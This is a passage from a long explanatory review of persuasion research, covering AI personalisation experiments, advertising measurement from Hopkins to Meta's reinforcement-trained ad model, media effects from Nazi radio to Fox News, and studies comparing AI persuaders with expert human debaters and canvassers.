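Hackenburg and Margetts suggested that GPT-4 might have had a stereotyped idea of what, say, a young Democrat believes. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with two critics that their own result did not prove AI personalisation ineffective. A later model, or a conversation instead of a single message, might do better.

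*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to show that GPT-4 can use personal information to persuade people more effectively than human debaters can. Nine hundred people held short debates with either GPT-4 or another person, and some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2 per cent higher when they faced GPT-4 with this information than when they faced a person without it. Human debaters who received the information did no better than those who didn't.

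The researchers also reported at first that GPT-4 did significantly better with the profile than without it, but that result came from a calculation error. *Author Correction* (2026) estimates that the profile improved GPT-4's odds by 48.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.9 per cent worse to 127.6 per cent better. The experiment was too small to settle whether the profile helped.

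In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested three ways of personalising political conversations in experiments with 76,977 British adults. Besides demographic facts, the models could draw on each person's initial opinion and their written reasons for holding it. Personalisation added 0.43 points to an attitude shift of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point. This fits the result from r/changemyview, where profiling the posters made no detectable difference.

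Jacob Teeny, a marketing professor who takes a more favourable view, argues that demographic facts are too broad and that values and personality should work better. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), he describes AI as industrialising influence by giving each person the attention of a well-informed individual seller. There is some support for him:

- Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when AI had fitted them to their personality.
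- Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that such advertisements kept their advantage when a pop-up warned people about the targeting.
- *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study, but not in another. Appeals written for the wrong sort of person did worse in both.

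Ratings are weaker evidence than donations, since people can admire an advertisement without changing their minds. The failures with mismatched messages also suggest that a persuader who guesses wrong about a listener may do worse than one who doesn't guess.

The strongest recent evidence that personalisation makes messages more persuasive comes from *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026). In the study, 240 people ranked three similar pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then ranked them again. When the chatbot framed its arguments around the person's circumstances and values, 59.2 per cent changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 per cent when it did not. The recommendation and the evidence were the same in both cases. Imitating the person's communication style made no reliable difference. People noticed the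 personalisation and felt more influenced, but they didn't rate the chatbot as more trustworthy or correct.

The stock and political results may differ because few people have a firm opinion about three anonymous drug companies, and because someone's circumstances are more relevant to choosing an investment than to deciding whether the government should build power stations. The stock experiment is also small, and nobody has repeated it at the scale of the political ones.

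The DeepMind study gave mixed results on whether memory makes people more compliant. People who had used the personalised chatbot with a memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions than people whose chatbot knew nothing about them, but neither personalised chatbot made people feel closer to it or accept more of its impossible suggestions. Both personalised chatbots made people less inclined to follow their advice after the first day. The one with a memory had nothing to remember at that point, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off.

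In a conversation, the listener's replies soon reveal their views, even to a chatbot without a profile. A profile partly duplicates this information, which would explain why it adds so little. It may still be worth using, because software can add the details for almost nothing if the operator already has them. Hiring researchers to write a separate letter to every voter would not be worth it for a gain of 0.43 points.

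AI may also have a greater advantage over human copywriters in general appeals, such as expert authority or popularity, than in advertisements written for a certain personality. In Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues' *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people preferred AI's advertisements to those by human experts by 59.1 to 40.9 per cent when the advertisements used general appeals. When both had written for a certain personality, preferences were about even, at 51.1 to 48.9 per cent. AI did best with appeals to authority, which Bernays had used to sell bacon.

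### Claude Hopkins and the keyed coupon

The American copywriter Claude Hopkins relied less on theories about the audience. He did research customers beforehand, and described a colleague who spent weeks selling a product from house to house before writing about it. But he thought that even experienced advertisers often guessed wrong nine times in ten, so the buyers had to decide. Hopkins's *Scientific Advertising* (1923) explains a method that clerks could run as an algorithm, a fixed series of steps:

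1. Write several advertisements for the same product, with different headlines, pictures or offers.
2. Put a coupon in each, with its own code or "key", so that every reply shows which advertisement prompted it.
3. Publish them and count the replies to each one.
4. Divide the cost of each advertisement by its replies, and later by the customers it brought in.
5. Keep the cheapest, write new versions to compete with it, and repeat.

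Hopkins gave the example of a five-dollar article sold by post. The first advertisement cost 85 cents per reply. A second man wrote one that he thought was better, but it cost $14.20 per reply. A third man's advertisement averaged 41 cents per reply over two years. At 250,000 replies a year, replacing the first advertisement with the third would save $110,000 a year.

For goods sold in shops, Hopkins compared results between towns instead of coupon returns. A trial in four or five towns cost $3,000 to $5,000, and he wrote that advertisers could now "let the thousands decide what the millions will do". For one food company, he tried over fifty plans in five years and ended with one that cut the cost of selling by 75 per cent. Agencies kept the records when employees left, so a new copywriter could start from the best advertisement so far. This system of testing and record-keeping was much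 closer to a persuasion machine than Bernays's firm was.

Hopkins overstated how certain the results were. He called advertising a science and claimed that averages from small trials "always hold". Suppose two advertisements each reach 10,000 readers, and the first brings 120 replies and the second 150. The reply rates are 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, a difference of 0.3 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is:

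√(0.012 × 0.988 / 10,000 + 0.015 × 0.985 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0016, or 0.16 points

The difference is about 1.8 times its standard error, short of the 1.96 needed to meet the usual 5 per cent threshold, so an advertiser can't rule out that the two are equally good. With 20,000 readers each and the same reply rates, the test would clearly favour the second.

If the two advertisements cost the same, it still makes sense to run the second, since it is more likely to be the better one. But it would be a mistake to treat its headline as a general rule of advertising. An agency that compares fifty pairs of equally good advertisements can expect two or three pairs to pass the threshold by luck, and it would then teach its trainees rules based on chance results.

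### Why returns to advertising are hard to measure

The effect of advertising was easiest to measure in mail order, because few people would order the article without having seen the advertisement. A department store's customers would buy things without advertising, so the store has to find out how much more they buy because of it. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the economists Randall Lewis and Justin Rao examined 25 large online experiments, mostly for American retailers and financial firms, and found that even experiments with millions of customers often couldn't show whether a campaign had made money.

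One of their illustrations shows why. A campaign costs 14 cents per person, and the retailer keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit. The campaign has to raise sales by 28 cents per person to break even and by 35 cents to earn a 25 per cent return. Average sales are $7 per person with a standard deviation of $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend hundreds of dollars.

With a million people in each group, the standard error of the difference in sales is 75 × √(2/1,000,000), or about 11 cents. The gap between a campaign that breaks even and a very profitable one is only 7 cents. The retailer would need nearly nine million people in each group to tell the two campaigns apart at the 5 per cent threshold.

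An agency can keep its clients convinced for years without anyone knowing whether its advertising persuades customers. Neither a large budget nor a disappointing experiment proves whether advertising works. This uncertainty also gives advertisers a reason to count something that happens more often than sales.

### Online tests and ranked feeds

On a website, software can do the work of Hopkins's clerks. In an A/B test, it shows each visitor one of two versions at random and records what the visitor does. Random assignment makes this more reliable than comparing towns or newspapers, whose audiences may differ. Barack Obama's first presidential campaign tested 24 combinations of a button and a picture or video on about 310,000 visitors to its sign-up page. The best combination raised the share who signed up from 8.3 to 11.6 per cent. Campaign staff had favoured a video, but every video did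 worse than the original picture.

A ranked feed runs a similar process on other people's messages. For each post a user might see, software predicts how likely the user is to like it, comment on it or share it. It multiplies each probability by a number of points and adds up the results:

score = points for a like × chance of a like + points for a comment × chance of a comment + …

The posts with the highest scores appear first, and the user's response improves the next prediction. The platform's staff still choose how many points each kind of response is worth. From 2017, Facebook gave an angry-face reaction five times the weight of a like, as the Washington Post reported from internal documents in 2021. The company later cut the angry reaction's weight to zero.

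A ranking system can make political posts more negative without anyone at the platform writing or wanting the attacks, because people who post soon learn what the ranking rewards. According to internal Facebook research that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021, one Polish party's team said the negative share of its posts had risen from about half to 80 per cent after a change in Facebook's ranking.

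Engagement ranking may change what people see more than what they believe. Smitha Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking showed people more political posts that were angry and hostile than a chronological feed did, and that users didn't prefer the political posts it selected. But when Andrew Guess and colleagues gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election, the users spent less time on the platforms and their political attitudes did not change significantly. The experiment doesn't rule out slower effects on a whole society, because three months is a short time to undo years of use and everyone else still had the ranked feed.

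### Software that writes the variants

Persado, an American company founded in 2012, automated part of the copywriter's job before ChatGPT. *How marketers are increasingly using A.I. to persuade you to buy* (Morris, 2020) describes how its software split a human-written advertisement into elements such as layout, wording and emotional appeal. The software then produced sixteen versions from a database of more than a million marketing phrases and showed them to test audiences. In an advertisement for an electronics sale, telling customers they were on a list worked better than telling them the sale would end soon. Persado required a person to approve the wording before wider release.

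The company said it could learn about thousands of combinations by testing sixteen versions. Statisticians have a standard way to do this. If an advertisement has fifteen elements with two options each, there are 32,768 combinations, but sixteen carefully chosen versions can include each option eight times. Testers can then estimate what a red button adds by comparing the eight versions that have one with the eight that don't. This works only if the elements don't affect one another much. Wojtowicz's proof about choosing facts concerns the opposite case, in which each fact can change what the others mean.

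Meta went further and used results to train the writer. Its advertisers can enter a text and have a language model suggest variations. The first version of the model had learned by imitating examples. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Meta trained a new one, AdLlama:

- They collected past advertisements that were identical except for the text, and marked the text with more clicks per view as the better one.
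- From these pairs, they trained a second model to score any advertisement by how well it was likely to do.
- AdLlama then wrote new texts, received scores, and adjusted itself to make high-scoring texts more likely. This is reinforcement learning. Penalties kept it from writing at great length or straying too far from the original model's language.

In a ten-week experiment in 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to either AdLlama or the imitation model. AdLlama raised the share of views that led to a click from about 3.1 to 3.3 per cent, a relative gain of 6.7 per cent, with a confidence interval from less than 1 to about 13 per cent. Advertisers using AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more ad variations. The experiment didn't compare either model with human copywriters, and advertisers could edit or ignore the suggestions.

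Hopkins's testing produced a winning advertisement and some rules for the staff, whereas Meta uses results to train the model that writes the advertisements. The model then applies what worked for one bookshop to every restaurant and shoe shop that uses the tool. The version in the experiment was trained only once, on old records. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of its own advertisements back into training, and note that the method would suit customer service or public health messages just as well.

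### What a click leaves out

Hopkins judged advertisements by the cost of each customer rather than by replies, because an advertisement might attract people who only wanted the free sample. Meta's researchers acknowledge that advertisers really want purchases, but they trained on clicks because purchases are much rarer and therefore noisier, the same problem Lewis and Rao described.

Some people who click on an advertisement would have bought anyway. When eBay stopped paying for advertisements on searches for its name, the economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that 99.5 per cent of the lost clicks came back through the free search results.

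A click is even weaker evidence of belief. People click out of curiosity, by accident or because a headline annoys them, and someone convinced by an advertisement may never click. A loop that rewards clicks will therefore favour intriguing headlines over convincing arguments when the two conflict. Developers can avoid this by asking people for their opinion before and after a conversation and training a model on the change, but this is slower and more expensive than counting clicks.

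Even a purchase or a changed opinion doesn't show that the person is better off. The futurist Gray Scott, whom Morris interviewed, imagined a grandmother who presses the buy button although she can't pay her bills. The software would record her purchase as a success and make the same appeal to the next customer like her. The advertiser would learn of her regret only if she returned the goods or complained, and in most systems that information goes to a different department.

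## How far mass persuasion moved people

Counting clicks or redeemed coupons seldom shows how many people acted because of a message. Researchers have used comparison groups to measure this for advertisements, doorstep visits, newspapers and radio stations, and their findings seem to conflict. Most experiments found that American election campaigns changed very few people's votes, but a study of the Rwandan genocide attributed the participation of tens of thousands of perpetrators to a single radio station.

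### The persuasion rate

A raw difference between two groups can mislead, because some people in the treated group never see the message and others would have acted anyway. The persuasion rate corrects for both. It is the share of people who received a message and changed their behaviour because of it, among those who would not have acted that way anyway. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced it in 2007, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, used it to compare studies of consumers, voters and donors:

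f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

T stands for the treated group and C for the control group. In each group, y is the share who act as the persuader wants and e is the share who receive the message. The last term, y0, is the share who would act that way without a message.

The formula assumes that the message persuades the same proportion of the people it reaches in both groups. The share of a group who act is then y = y0 + e × f × (1 − y0), with f written as a proportion. The first term is the share who would have acted anyway, and the second is the share who act only because the message persuaded them. Subtracting the control group's equation from the treated group's and rearranging gives the formula.

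Suppose a radio appeal for blood donors reaches 60 per cent of people in towns with good reception and 20 per cent in towns with poor reception, and that 33 per cent and 30 per cent of people, respectively, give blood. A 40-point difference in exposure produced a 3-point difference in donation, so reaching everybody would add 3 / 0.4 = 7.5 points. The appeal also reached some people in the towns with poor reception, which accounts for 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.5 points of their 30. Without it, 28.5 per cent would have given blood, leaving 71.5 per cent to persuade. The persuasion rate is the share of that remaining group who would give because of the appeal, which is 7.5 / 71.5, or about 10.5 per cent.

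The estimated persuasion rate depends heavily on the exposure figures. When nobody knows how many people saw a message, DellaVigna and Gentzkow assume that everyone in the treated group did and nobody in the control group did, which gives a lower bound on the rate. Underestimating exposure makes the estimate too high. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual calculation often overstates the true rate. That calculation also treats listeners and non-listeners as equally persuadable, which is unlikely when people choose what to listen to.

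These are some of the rates in the survey:

| Message | What people did | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Doorstep visit, New Haven, 1998 | Voted | 15.6% |
| One to three postcards, same election | Voted | 1.0% |
| Extra clothing catalogues, sent to frequent buyers | Bought something | 7.0% |
| Doorstep appeal for a university | Gave money | 29.7% |
| Fox News on local cable, 2000 | Voted Republican | 11.6% |
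| Independent television station NTV, Russia, 1999 | Voted against the government party | 10.2% |
| Free subscription to the Washington Post, 2005 | Voted Democratic | 20.0% |

The doorstep visits asked for things that few people object to, such as voting or giving a little money, so their high rates don't show that a visitor could change anyone's politics. The Washington Post figure is uncertain because it relies on survey answers. In the same experiment, free copies of the right-wing Washington Times also seemed to raise the Democratic vote, though chance could explain that.

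A message with a high persuasion rate can still have a tiny effect on an election. Fox News raised the Republican vote by only about 0.4 percentage points, because few people in each town watched it. In the 2010 version of their survey, DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that the estimates are hard to compare because the studies differed so much in their methods and the outcomes they measured.

### Soldiers and voters in the 1940s

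During the Second World War, the American army showed recruits *Why We Fight*, a series of films by the Hollywood director Frank Capra. The psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues tested the films and published the results in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949). They showed some units one of the films, *The Battle of Britain*, kept others as a control group, and later gave everyone an anonymous questionnaire that seemed unrelated to the film.

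The men learned a good deal from the film. About 78 per cent of those who had seen it knew that the British had protected their planes by scattering them around the airfields, compared with 21 per cent of the control group. Opinions about the British war effort shifted less. The army had made the films to increase the men's willingness to fight, but that hardly changed.

Hovland's team shifted opinion much more with a radio talk arguing that the war against Japan would last long after Germany's defeat. The share of men who expected more than another year and a half of fighting rose from about 37 to 59 per cent, while the control group's share barely changed. Few soldiers can have had firm views on the length of the Pacific war, and nobody was campaigning to convince them it would be short.

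In 1940 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues interviewed 600 voters in Erie County, Ohio, up to seven times between May and November, during the presidential campaign. Only about 8 per cent switched parties, and over half became firmer in their original choice. Those who followed the campaign most closely were, if anything, less likely to switch. Many voters got their politics from better-informed friends and relatives, whom Lazarsfeld called opinion leaders. Bernays had assumed much the same, but the Ohio interviews don't show that an outsider could have steered these leaders.

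For decades afterwards, researchers spoke of the "minimal effects" of mass communication. The Ohio panel doesn't really support such a general conclusion. The whole county was exposed to the campaign, so there was no control group. A wavering Republican whom the campaign kept in the party would also have counted as unmoved.

### Election campaigns

Experiments can supply the missing control group. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), Kalla and Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments on post, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertisements with nine studies of their own. Their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Their best guess from the earlier experiments was that contact in the last two months persuaded one voter in 800, and the most optimistic figure they thought defensible was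 one in 175.

Their own studies tested doorstep conversations, which should be the most persuasive kind of contact. Working America, a political organisation with experienced canvassers, first recruited voters to what looked like a general opinion survey. In most of the studies, canvassers then visited them and delivered either a political message or an unrelated one, chosen at random. For the political message, they asked which issue mattered most to the voter and explained the candidates' records on it. Later surveys compared the two groups. Across all the experiments on personal contact close to a general election, both theirs and earlier ones, the average effect was 0.58 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

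These canvassers could persuade people in other circumstances. A week after their visits during a 2015 primary for mayor of Philadelphia, support for their candidate was about 11 points higher. Campaigns on ballot measures, where people vote on a policy, moved votes by about 3 points on average. Voters in a general election can choose by party label, which they can't do in a primary or on a ballot measure. Kalla and Broockman argue that by the last weeks of a general election, most voters have also heard everything they care to remember about the candidates.

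Persuasion early in general election campaigns tended to fade. In August 2016, doorstep visits in Ohio raised support for the Democratic candidate for the Senate by roughly 6 points, but the effect had gone by election day. In an earlier experiment, television advertising for Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, had an effect that disappeared within a week.

Campaigns that run experiments to find out whom they can persuade may be an exception. In *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading*, Kalla and Broockman report that choosing voters this way gained Working America an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state. But in the full paper, they say this result could be a fluke.

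Television advertisements did little better than canvassers, even right after people watched them. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message*, by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, reports 59 experiments with 34,000 Americans, run every week for 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign. Participants watched either recent campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. The campaign advertisements moved opinions of the candidates by 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5, equivalent to about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Voting intentions moved by 0.7 percentage points, which chance could explain.

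The effects were similar for attacks and praise, and for Democrats, Republicans and independents. Chance could account for most of the variation between advertisements. According to the paper's *Errata*, the largest favourable estimate was 0.432 points, for an advertisement called "Example" in the week of 31 October. Researchers who had run only that experiment might well have published a theory to explain the advertisement's effect.

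Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) found a similarly small effect on actual votes when they randomised online advertisements by voting district. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, a 2026 paper, argues that averages like these can hide effects on the small groups a campaign targets. This is fair, but the paper is about discouraging people from voting, which is probably easier than getting them to change sides.

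Rival campaigns cancelling each other out can't explain these results, because when an experiment randomises individual voters, the other party doesn't know who received a message and can't target its reply at only those voters.

### Television brands and eBay

Companies might persuade people more easily than political campaigns do, since few shoppers are as loyal to a soap as to a party. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, studied 288 American brands of packaged goods. Advertisers buy most television time months ahead and in bulk, so the amount of advertising a town sees in a given week is partly due to chance. They compared sales in the same shops when chance led to more or less advertising, after adjusting for season, price and national trends.

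They let each advertisement go on working for up to a year by treating advertising as a stock that wears away:

stock = this week's advertising + δ × last week's + δ² × the week before's + …

Here δ is the fraction of the effect that survives from one week to the next. For the median brand, 1 per cent more advertising raised sales by 0.014 per cent, so doubling the advertising would raise them by about 1 per cent. Two thirds of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. Published studies had usually reported effects about ten times as large. For more than 80 per cent of brands, the last dollar spent in a given week lost money. Only about a third of brands seemed to gain from advertising at all, although these estimates are uncertain because advertising returns are hard to measure.

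Managers may overspend because they believe the older studies, or because an analysis showing that their advertising lost money could hurt their careers. The results don't extend to every product. In an earlier study of a new yoghurt, Daniel Ackerberg found that one more commercial a week had the same effect as a 10-cent price cut on households that had never tried it. Among households that had already bought it, the commercial's effect was a fifth as large and might have been zero.

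Blake, Nosko and Tadelis found the same split at eBay. Besides testing advertisements on searches for the company's name, they had eBay stop all its Google advertising in about 30 per cent of American regions for two months. Sales in those regions fell by less than 1 per cent, which could have been due to chance, and the economists estimated that eBay was losing 63 cents of every dollar it spent. The advertisements brought in new and occasional customers, but most of the money went on regular customers, who would have come to the site anyway.

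### Radio, schools and cable television

Most of the evidence for strong effects comes from studies of broadcasters and governments that could reach the same people repeatedly. Nobody randomised these audiences, so researchers rely on accidents of geography, such as a hill that blocks a radio signal to one village but not the next.

Germany is an unusually good test because control of its radio changed suddenly. In the last years of the Weimar Republic, political news on the radio favoured the government, and Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues found in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015) that the Nazi vote grew more slowly where reception was good. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the stations. By the election of 5 March, radio was helping the Nazis. They were also arresting and beating their opponents during those five weeks, but they did so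 where reception was poor too, so terror alone doesn't easily explain the difference.

Later broadcasts helped the Nazi Party recruit members and encouraged ordinary Germans to denounce Jews to the authorities. But Adena and colleagues found that anti-Semitic broadcasts worked best where anti-Semitism had long been common and backfired where it had been rare.

Schools had a longer-lasting effect. *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 that asked Germans, for example, whether Jews were exploiting their status as victims for money. After half a century in a country that officially rejected anti-Semitism, people who had grown up under the Nazis were still much more hostile to Jews than those born earlier or later. They were two to three times as likely as the population as a whole to hold extreme views.

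Comparing people by year of birth can't isolate the effect of Nazi schooling, because those who were children in 1940 also experienced the war differently from their parents. But the increase in anti-Semitism was greatest in districts that had supported anti-Semitic parties before 1914, which wartime childhoods alone would not explain. Voigtländer and Voth think schooling probably had more effect than radio or cinema.

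During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the radio station RTLM urged listeners to kill the Tutsi minority. David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages where hills blocked the station's signal with villages where they didn't, using later prosecutions to measure how many people had taken part. In a 2014 article, he attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or a tenth of the total, to the broadcasts. Much of the effect came from the growth of militias in neighbouring villages where reception was poor.

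The political scientist Scott Straus had taken a more sceptical view of the radio's influence in 2007, after interviewing convicted perpetrators, who mostly described pressure from local leaders and neighbours who came to fetch them. The two accounts are compatible, because Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that nine tenths of the participation had causes other than the radio. His result also does not show that listeners changed their beliefs. Some may have learned from RTLM mainly that the authorities wanted the killing and would not punish it.

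Democracies provide milder examples. Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, had tens of millions of American radio listeners in the 1930s. He first supported Franklin Roosevelt, then turned against him. In a 2021 article, Tianyi Wang used differences in radio reception to estimate that each standard deviation of extra exposure to Coughlin's programme cut Roosevelt's 1936 vote share by about 2 percentage points, and by more in heavily Catholic counties. Roosevelt still won 46 of the 48 states, and the candidate Coughlin backed got less than 2 per cent of the vote.

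Fox News began in 1996, and cable companies added it in some towns years before others, largely for reasons unrelated to politics. DellaVigna and Kaplan compared 9,256 towns in the 2000 election and found that the channel raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 percentage points. They estimated that it had persuaded between 3 and 28 per cent of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, depending on how they counted the audience. Even such a small effect could have mattered that year, since George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

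### Channels, repetition and willing audiences

In each of these cases the persuader controlled a channel and could decide what the audience heard every day or every week, whereas a political advertiser controls only the thirty seconds it buys between other people's programmes. The reversal in Germany suggests that a monopoly helped, but it wasn't necessary. Russia's NTV moved votes in 1999 although every other major network supported the government.

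The effect of repetition is harder to separate from the effect of controlling a channel, since a station's owner can usually do both. The two political scientists who studied campaign contact came close to isolating repetition in a later study, in which they paid regular Fox viewers to watch CNN for up to seven hours a week in September 2020. The viewers' beliefs about current events changed noticeably, and so did some of their opinions, but most of the changes faded after the payments stopped and they went back to Fox. A month of viewing had a larger effect than a single doorstep visit, but it also seems to have needed repeating to last.

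Audiences were often already inclined to agree, and the most responsive listeners seem to have been those who had not yet acted on that inclination. A message can't persuade someone who already does what the persuader wants. Coughlin did best with Catholics who trusted a priest but might otherwise have voted for Roosevelt, and Nazi radio did best with people whose prejudice had not yet led them to denounce a neighbour.

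In Germany and Rwanda, unlike in the American cases, the governments or militias behind the message could also reward and punish people, so not all of the change in behaviour was persuasion. The choice of which broadcasters to study may also be biased. Economists write about Coughlin because he was famous, and are unlikely to look for radio preachers who changed nothing.

### Are people hard to fool?

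The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that mass persuasion mostly fails. In his account, if listening to others had usually harmed the listener, people would have evolved to stop listening, and communication would have died out. Humans therefore evolved what he and his colleagues call epistemic vigilance. They check a claim against what they already believe, ask whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and change their minds mainly when they get good reasons.

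On this view, propaganda succeeds when it tells people what they already think or gives them an excuse for what they want to do. Mercier adds that many foolish beliefs have little influence on behaviour. In 1969 a rumour spread in the French city of Orléans that Jewish shopkeepers were kidnapping young women from their fitting rooms. Many people repeated it and some stared at the shops, but hardly anyone acted as if they really thought women were locked in the cellar.

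Vigilance depends on knowing who is behind a message, which front groups hide. Children also have less knowledge to check a claim against, and they can't easily avoid a teacher. Mercier's argument is therefore strongest for adults who hear an openly partisan message on a subject they know.

The main reply predates his book. In 1978 the sociologist Todd Gitlin complained that Lazarsfeld's successors had looked for short-term changes in individual opinions because those were easy to measure, and had then declared the media weak. He thought the media's real power was to determine, over years, what people regard as normal. Kalla and Broockman concede part of this point, noting that a campaign may have cumulative effects that don't appear in tests of a single contact.

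Whether small effects can add up depends on how fast they fade. Suppose that a week of messages moves opinion by 1 point and that a fraction d of any effect survives each week. If the messages continue, the total levels off at:

1 + d + d² + d³ + … = 1/(1 − d)

If a campaign adds 1 point each week and half the accumulated effect survives to the next, the total never passes 2 points, but if nine tenths survives, it approaches 10. An experiment that measured only the first week would show 1 point in both cases. The effect of the Perry advertisements vanished within a week, so their total would be near the bottom of this range. A change in custom may last much longer, because people who adopt it set an example for their neighbours.

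Experiments with a control group also have trouble detecting anything that reaches the whole country at once. The study of 288 brands removed national trends before estimating the effect of advertising. If decades of advertising had made fizzy drinks with lunch seem normal everywhere, the study couldn't have detected that change.

Gitlin's position would be hard to refute if nobody could ever test it, but a few researchers have:

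- Matthew Gentzkow compared American counties that got television earlier or later in the 1950s. Turnout in congressional elections fell by about 2 percentage points per decade of television, apparently because people gave up local newspapers and knew less about local politics.
- In Brazil, Eliana La Ferrara and colleagues found in 2012 that women had fewer children once the Globo network reached their area. Most of the heroines in its soap operas had one child or none. The effect was about as large as that of 1.6 extra years of schooling.
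- Elizabeth Levy Paluck had Rwandan communities listen to a radio soap opera for a year, and chose at random whether it dealt with reconciliation or with health. In her 2009 report, the reconciliation story did little to change listeners' own beliefs. It did change what they thought other people accepted, and they became readier to disagree openly and to share decisions.

The evidence on election advertising and doorstep visits supports Mercier, at least for voters who know the parties. The results for established brands mostly support him too, though they can't rule out a slow effect on whole markets. The results for Hovland's radio talk and the new yoghurt suggest that adults are fairly easy to persuade on matters they know little about. This is consistent with Mercier's view, because taking a stranger's word is often sensible when one has no better information.

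German radio broadcasts changed votes within weeks, which is more than Mercier's argument implies, but they backfired in less anti-Semitic places, as his argument predicts. The studies of Nazi schooling, Brazilian soap operas and Paluck's listeners support Gitlin's view. But neither Globo's scriptwriters nor the early television stations were trying to change how many children women had or whether people voted, so the studies of their programmes show that the media can change customs, not that a persuader can do it on purpose.

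Bernays set out to change customs, and historians still dispute whether he succeeded. His march on Fifth Avenue lasted an afternoon, while Brazilian viewers saw small families on television almost every evening for years.

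## How far conversational AI moves people in experiments

In 2025, the best summary of the evidence was still that AI persuaded people about as well as humans did. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports on a review in which Huang and Wang pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. They found no difference between AI and humans in effects on attitudes or behaviour, but AI was worse at changing what people intended to do. Their review dates from 2023 and includes formats such as AI newscasts, which have little in common with today's chatbots.

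Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, looked only at language models. They found seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared models directly with people. Because the studies used different scales, they divided each difference by the standard deviation of the answers:

g = (average effect of AI − average effect of people) / standard deviation

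The combined result was g = 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 30 points, that is an AI advantage of 0.6 points, and the top of the interval is 2.7 points.

Results from the seven studies differed by more than chance would explain, so their average is hard to interpret. Five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and in seven of the twelve, people read a single message instead of holding a conversation. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), which used conversations, found that AI outperformed crowd workers who earned bonuses for steering people's answers in a quiz. When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for model, topic and format, AI did much better in conversations than with single messages. But they estimated five adjustments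 from twelve results, which they warn can produce patterns that aren't real.

Larger experiments have since supported the advantage of conversation. In the experiments with 76,977 British adults that also tested personalisation, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted attitudes by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message shifted attitudes by 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6. However, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

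### AI against debaters and canvassers

Crowd workers are a low standard for human persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tried to give human persuaders a much better chance in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The paper, first posted in June 2026 and later revised, covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

The three experiments on attitudes used ten statements about British policy. A web platform randomly assigned participants to a text conversation with a persuading AI, a live human persuader or a control chatbot. The persuading AIs, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, were instructed to argue from information. Participants were not told whether their partner was human. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

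| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Attitude shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

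The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 crowd workers, who had competed for three weeks in four elimination rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the ten statements by voting on which they could argue best. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The top four in each group won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The debaters and tournament winners also earned about £8 more per conversation, depending on how they did compared with AI.

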